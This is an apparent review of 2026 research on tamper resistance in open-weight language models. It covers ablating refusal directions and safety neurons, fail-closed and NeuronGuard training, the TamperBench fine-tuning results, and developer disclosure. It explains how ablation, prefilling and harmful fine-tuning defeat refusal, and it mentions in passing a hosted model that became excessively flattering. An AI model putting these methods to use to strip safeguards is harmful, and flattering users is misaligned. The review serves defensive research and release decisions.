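Coalson and Hong designed their method to close this loophole, so that the model still refuses when part of its refusal mechanism is missing. In each of up to ten training rounds, they use the optimization method of Wollschläger and colleagues to find a direction that controls refusal, and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests with every direction on the list ablated.

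Ablating several directions one after another doesn't work if they overlap. Take h = (2, 1, 3) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the first leaves (0, 1, 3), and then removing the second leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 3), which has a signal along the first direction again. The method avoids this by removing everything in the space that the directions span:

h' = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the listed directions. In the example, h' = (0, 0, 3), which has no component along either direction.

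The training data consist of 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 4,700 harmless requests. The model generates the refusals itself, which worked better than using another model's. On harmless requests, training penalizes the model for departing from its original token probabilities.

The paper calls the models before this treatment "base" models, but they are finished chat models that already refuse harmful requests. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of post-training and is not evidence about models that have only been pretrained.

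The table compares this treatment with four others. The first column of figures shows harmful compliance after ablation, averaged over four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B) and two kinds of refusal direction, one found by averaging activations and the other by optimization. The last column shows how often the same models answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. All figures are percentages.

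| Extra training | Harmful compliance after ablation | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 92.0 |
| Recovering from a harmful opening | 12.1 | 49.0 |
| Changes to the input's numerical code (CAT) | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Changes to internal activations (LAT) | 22.4 | 55.0 |
| Random ablation of one direction (DeepRefusal) | 11.8 | 56.5 |
| Ablation of all directions found (fail-closed) | 2.5 | 75.5 |

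Every treatment made refusal much harder to ablate, including three that never ablate a refusal direction during training. This is strong evidence that fragility depends on the kind of post-training. It also shows that training can help without making the model practise refusing with that direction ablated.

All five treatments also made the models refuse more harmless requests. A model that is more inclined to refuse will keep more of its refusals after any ablation, as the imitation-trained models of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado may have done. That could explain much of CAT's result, since its models answered fewer than half of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It explains less of the fail-closed result, because that treatment had both the lowest harmful compliance and the least over-refusal of the five. Before the fail-closed treatment, ablating the averaged direction made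 Llama 3 8B give harmful answers to 92% of requests, and after the treatment it gave none. The share of harmless lookalikes answered fell only from 98% to 92%.

The over-refusal figures come from only 50 requests per model, so one answer changes a model's rate by two points. Coalson and Hong also trained on 200 other requests from the same test set, which should help their method on this measure. Their models still answered at least 96% of ordinary instructions. The effect on lookalikes varied widely. Llama 2's rate fell from 72% to 46%, while the rate for Qwen2.5 14B, which they left out of the ablation test, rose from 94% to 96%.

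DeepRefusal, the closest relative of ReFAT in the table, ablates the averaged refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions. It also trains the model to refuse after it has begun its answer by agreeing. Its figures here come from the developers of a competing method, who trained their own copies where there was no official model. In Granite 4.1 8B, a newer model, DeepRefusal did better against prompt attacks, with average harmful compliance of 0.7%, compared with 1.9% for fail-closed training. But it answered only 38% of the harmless lookalikes, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

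### Whether the new refusal mechanisms are independent

When Coalson and Hong ablated all ten training directions in the treated Llama 3 8B, harmful compliance rose only from 0% to 1%. They trained a second version by ablating just the newest direction in each round. This version also acquired several directions that caused refusals when added, but ablating all ten raised its harmful compliance to 97%. Having several refusal directions therefore did not protect the model unless training required it to refuse without any of them. The cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found in ordinary chat models had the same weakness.

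The 1% figure measures refusal with those ten directions removed, which the training directly rewarded. A harder test would be to search the finished model for new directions and remove several at once. The ablations in the table removed one direction at a time, and removing the optimized direction still led Llama 3 8B to give harmful answers to 17% of requests.

It is also unclear what the later rounds created. Harmful requests activated the first five directions two to three times as strongly as harmless ones did, but barely activated the last five. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model may have come to rely on nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss. Such mechanisms could be harder to ablate, or they could be easy to ablate with a method that nobody has tried on them.

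A different kind of ablation provides some independent evidence. Following Wei and colleagues, Coalson and Hong removed "neurons" that matter for refusal but not for general ability. The untreated Llama 3 8B reached 88% harmful compliance while losing 13% of its accuracy, whereas the treated model reached only 78% while losing nearly 25%. Dividing compliance by lost accuracy gives a rough selectivity of 6.8 for the untreated model and 3.1 for the treated one. The other models showed a similar contrast. Three of the four untreated models reached at least 85% compliance with less than an 8% loss, but the treated models generally had to lose about 19% first.

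Guessing on these six accuracy tests scores about 37.5%. If the losses are in percentage points, the treated Llama model fell from 61% to about 36%, which is no better than guessing. If they are relative, it fell to about 46% and lost roughly two thirds of its lead over guessing. Either way, the removal badly damaged the model, which is the purpose of this kind of defense. The compliance figures are less certain because the test only checked for standard refusal openings, so it can count damaged output as compliance.

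Prompt attacks succeeded against the treated models 1.6% of the time, averaged over five models and six attacks. Coalson and Hong optimized three of the attacks against each treated model. With LAT the rate was 2.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The treatment protected Llama 3 8B much less when the researchers began its answer with words of agreement. It then gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, even though removing a direction had little effect on it, so its refusals still depended on the opening words.

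None of the tests in the paper fine-tuned the treated models on harmful examples, and none used reasoning models.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop to neurons instead of directions. The method protects a chat model while a developer fine-tunes it for another task. At each layer, a simple classifier learns to separate harmful from harmless requests, and the 5% of neurons that contribute most to a "harmful" classification count as safety neurons. Training rewards refusal both with these neurons' activations set to zero and with the neurons intact, and penalizes differences between the output probabilities in the two cases. The method identifies the safety neurons again every 200 steps.

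The safety training sometimes pulls the weights against the task training. If the two gradients g₁ and g₂ have a negative dot product, the method picks one of them at random and removes the part that opposes the other:

ĝ₁ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

For example, if g₁ = (1, −1) and g₂ = (0, 2), the dot product is −2 and ĝ₁ = (1, 0). The step no longer opposes g₂ but keeps the part of g₁ that was perpendicular to g₂.

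Gao and colleagues tested NeuronGuard against a published attack that removes safety neurons. In three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to classify film reviews, harmful compliance after the attack was 81% to 89% without a defence and 2% to 4% with NeuronGuard. Identifying the neurons only once, at the start, instead of repeatedly raised harmful compliance in Llama 3.1 8B from 4% to 29%.

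Task accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points on film reviews and 2 to 7 points on school mathematics. The study measured only task accuracy and harmful compliance, and these tasks never call for a refusal, so the results would not show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests. This is a serious gap, given how much every treatment in the previous table increased such refusals.

NeuronGuard was tested against two adversaries who knew how it worked. One removed safety neurons, looked for the neurons that had taken over their role, and removed those as well. The other searched for safety neurons with nonlinear classifiers, which can find neurons that the defense's linear classifiers miss. Gao and colleagues report that the treated models remained robust to both, while existing defenses were highly vulnerable.

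They also offer a formal guarantee, but it is less useful than these tests. Suppose a layer has s safety neurons, and an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability α. The chance of exploiting at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − α)^s

With ten neurons and α = 0.2, P is 0.89. If the defence puts half the neurons out of the attacker's reach, s falls to 5 and P to 0.67. The proof gets this reduction by assuming that the attacker cannot use neurons ablated in training. But those neurons are active again in the released model, and anyone with the weights can change them. The theorem also compares only upper limits on the attacker's success, and reducing an upper limit does not guarantee a lower success rate.

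None of the six attacks in the study ablated a refusal direction. This omission matters because NeuronGuard trains every refusal toward a fixed template, and Labunets found that varied openings made refusal harder to ablate. Many neurons can also write along the same direction, so spreading refusal over more neurons doesn't necessarily spread it over more directions.

### Tampering with 21 models

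Someone who has a model's weights can tamper with it by any method, including further training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. Two are fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusal by accident. Six are forms of harmful fine-tuning, and one changes activations while the model runs. None of the nine ablates a refusal direction.

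For each model and each kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues searched over 40 configurations. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (a specific, convincing harmful answer). The researchers kept the configuration that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test, by more than 10% in relative terms. This limit has the same purpose as measuring selectivity. Without it, the version of Qwen3 8B rated most harmful scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and would have been of little practical use.

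In all 21 models, the worst kind of tampering raised the average score above 0.74. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| Model | Average over malicious tampering | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 4B, post-trained | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR | – | 0.76 |

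Post-training had opposite effects in two model families. Post-trained Qwen3 models generally ended up less harmful than their base versions at all four sizes tested. Instruction-tuned Llama 3 models ended up more harmful than their base versions, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

The score depends on the quality of the answers as well as on refusal, so these differences do not directly measure how fragile refusal is. In the Llama pairs, the base and instruct versions refused about equally often after tampering, but the instruct versions wrote better harmful answers. The post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often and wrote worse harmful answers. Even before tampering, the instruct version of Mistral 7B scored 0.64 and the base version 0.31, probably because the base model was bad at following instructions of any kind.

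Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with extra defenses, including one trained with ReFAT. CRL trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless content apart. It helped somewhat against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the score from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against malicious tampering. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues found no comparable benefit from the other three defenses, so ReFAT's training against ablation evidently did not carry over to fine-tuning.

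They then applied seven defenses themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. Adjusting two of the defenses helped against a weakened attack that used little training and little harmful data. In Qwen3 8B, adjusting one defense's default settings lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defenses still ended at 0.82 or higher, so how well a defense appears to work can depend heavily on the strength of the attack used to test it.

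Larger models were not safer in a preliminary test. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8B version 0.83.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that defenses built to resist fine-tuning often fail against simpler interventions that involve no training.

### Why removing information is no guarantee

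Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Attackers then cannot uncover the knowledge, but they can still train the model to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, ask whether the absence of the knowledge guarantees that learning it will be slow. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about another. They use "certificate" to mean a proven minimum number of training steps that an attacker would need.

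A one-weight model is enough to show that zero information cannot provide one. The input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model outputs ax. If the developer releases it with a = 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 raises a to 1, and the model is then always right. The released model contained no information about the answer but was one step away from learning it.

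Two models can give identical outputs but differ in how well they resist retraining by gradient descent. Suppose a model with weights a and b outputs abx for input x, and the correct answer is x. Releases with (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both output 0 for every input, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. One step of gradient descent takes the first release to (1, 1), where every answer is correct, but gradient descent never changes the second because both slopes are zero at (0, 0).

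Information can also survive when behavior has almost disappeared. For example, a single weight might start at 0. One harmful example moves it to 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the label, and each of three later safe examples halves it. The weight ends at 0.0625 or −0.0625, so the model's output is close to zero, but the label can still be read from the sign. If the harmful example had come last, the weight would contain the same information, but an attacker could restore the behavior sooner.

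Rosati and colleagues applied the argument to the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which had resisted relearning facts about biological threats. One part of a network's weights can often be scaled up and another scaled down without changing any output. In the two-weight example, (a, b) = (0.1, 10) and (1, 1) both give an output of x. But training behaves differently from the two starting points, because the slope for each weight depends on the size of the other.

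They fine-tuned the models with plain gradient descent for 293 steps. Accuracy on the training questions reached 58.5% in the model trained on filtered data and 68.9% in the one trained on unfiltered data. After a rescaling that left its outputs unchanged, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one.

Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artifact of how the weights happen to be scaled, but their results support a narrower conclusion. On questions held out from training, the unfiltered model reached 60.0% and the filtered model 45.3%. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score to 54.0%, which shrank the gap from about 15 points to 6. With three runs per condition, the true remaining gap could be larger or smaller. Rosati and colleagues also trained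 for 293 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps on a large body of text. The exact result about rescaling applies to plain gradient descent, and rescaling may have less effect with other training methods.

The theoretical point doesn't depend on these experiments. Filtering and unlearning can still slow an attacker down, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, but a guarantee would also have to limit how fast the weights can change under attack. The same reasoning applies to ablation. If a classifier finds no trace of a behavior in the released model's activations, that result doesn't establish a minimum amount of training needed to bring the behavior back.

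### What developers test and disclose

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews these safeguards. Papers that propose defenses often report that they withstand thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but even the best have lasted only several hundred steps in tests by other researchers.

Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether needing suitable data is a real barrier. They expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering burdensome.

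They also read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, the most popular from each of ten organizations as of October that year.

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
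| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss was the one exception on testing, as the company published a separate paper on harmful fine-tuning before release. Of the six reports that mention data selection, some give it only a few sentences, and some describe data for later safety training rather than filtering of the pretraining text. A developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it. Still, someone choosing among these models could not have learned from nine of the ten reports how well the safeguards survive a change to the weights.

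Most published tests of tamper resistance use fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant training against adversarial use of pruning, low-rank changes to the weights, attacks on activations, quantization and model merging. Work on ablation-resistant refusal has begun to fill part of this gap, but it rarely includes tests with fine-tuning.

### What ablation results can tell someone deciding whether to release weights

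A successful ablation is strong evidence to consider when deciding whether to release a model's weights. If removing one direction eliminates nearly all refusals and leaves general ability intact, at least one easy change defeats the safeguard, and others may exist. The developer should then judge the release by what the model can do when it does not refuse. Its normal refusal rate matters only for people who use the model as released.

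A developer can also inform that judgment by using ablation to disable refusal in a private copy and measuring how useful the answers are in areas such as biology or computer security. The result is a minimum estimate of what a determined user could obtain, because ablation can damage the model and fine-tuning can add missing knowledge. Testing after harmful fine-tuning would usually come closer to the maximum.

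A failed ablation supports a much weaker conclusion. The experimenter may have looked in the wrong place, as happened with one group of Chang and colleagues' models. Refusal may also survive because the model refuses too much in general. Fine-tuning can still remove refusals from a model that has withstood every ablation tried so far.

Training against ablation is still worthwhile. The fail-closed models were much harder to manipulate through prompts, which protects everyone who uses an unmodified copy, and the extra training takes little compute compared with the original post-training. A developer who hosts a model and keeps the weights private gets this benefit without exposing the model to ablation. The results also suggest that an openly released model would give fewer harmful answers in ordinary use, but they don't justify releasing a model whose capabilities would be too dangerous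 without refusals.

Ablation tests cannot show how much harm a release would add to what people can already do with other models and public information, or how that harm compares with the benefits for research and wider access. Casper and colleagues regard the added risk as uncertain. They note that early testing is more valuable for open-weight models because nobody can recall downloaded copies. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made a hosted model excessively flattering, it could go back to the previous version. Staged release, which starts with a limited group, gives a developer time to find such problems while it can still change the safeguards or keep the weights private.
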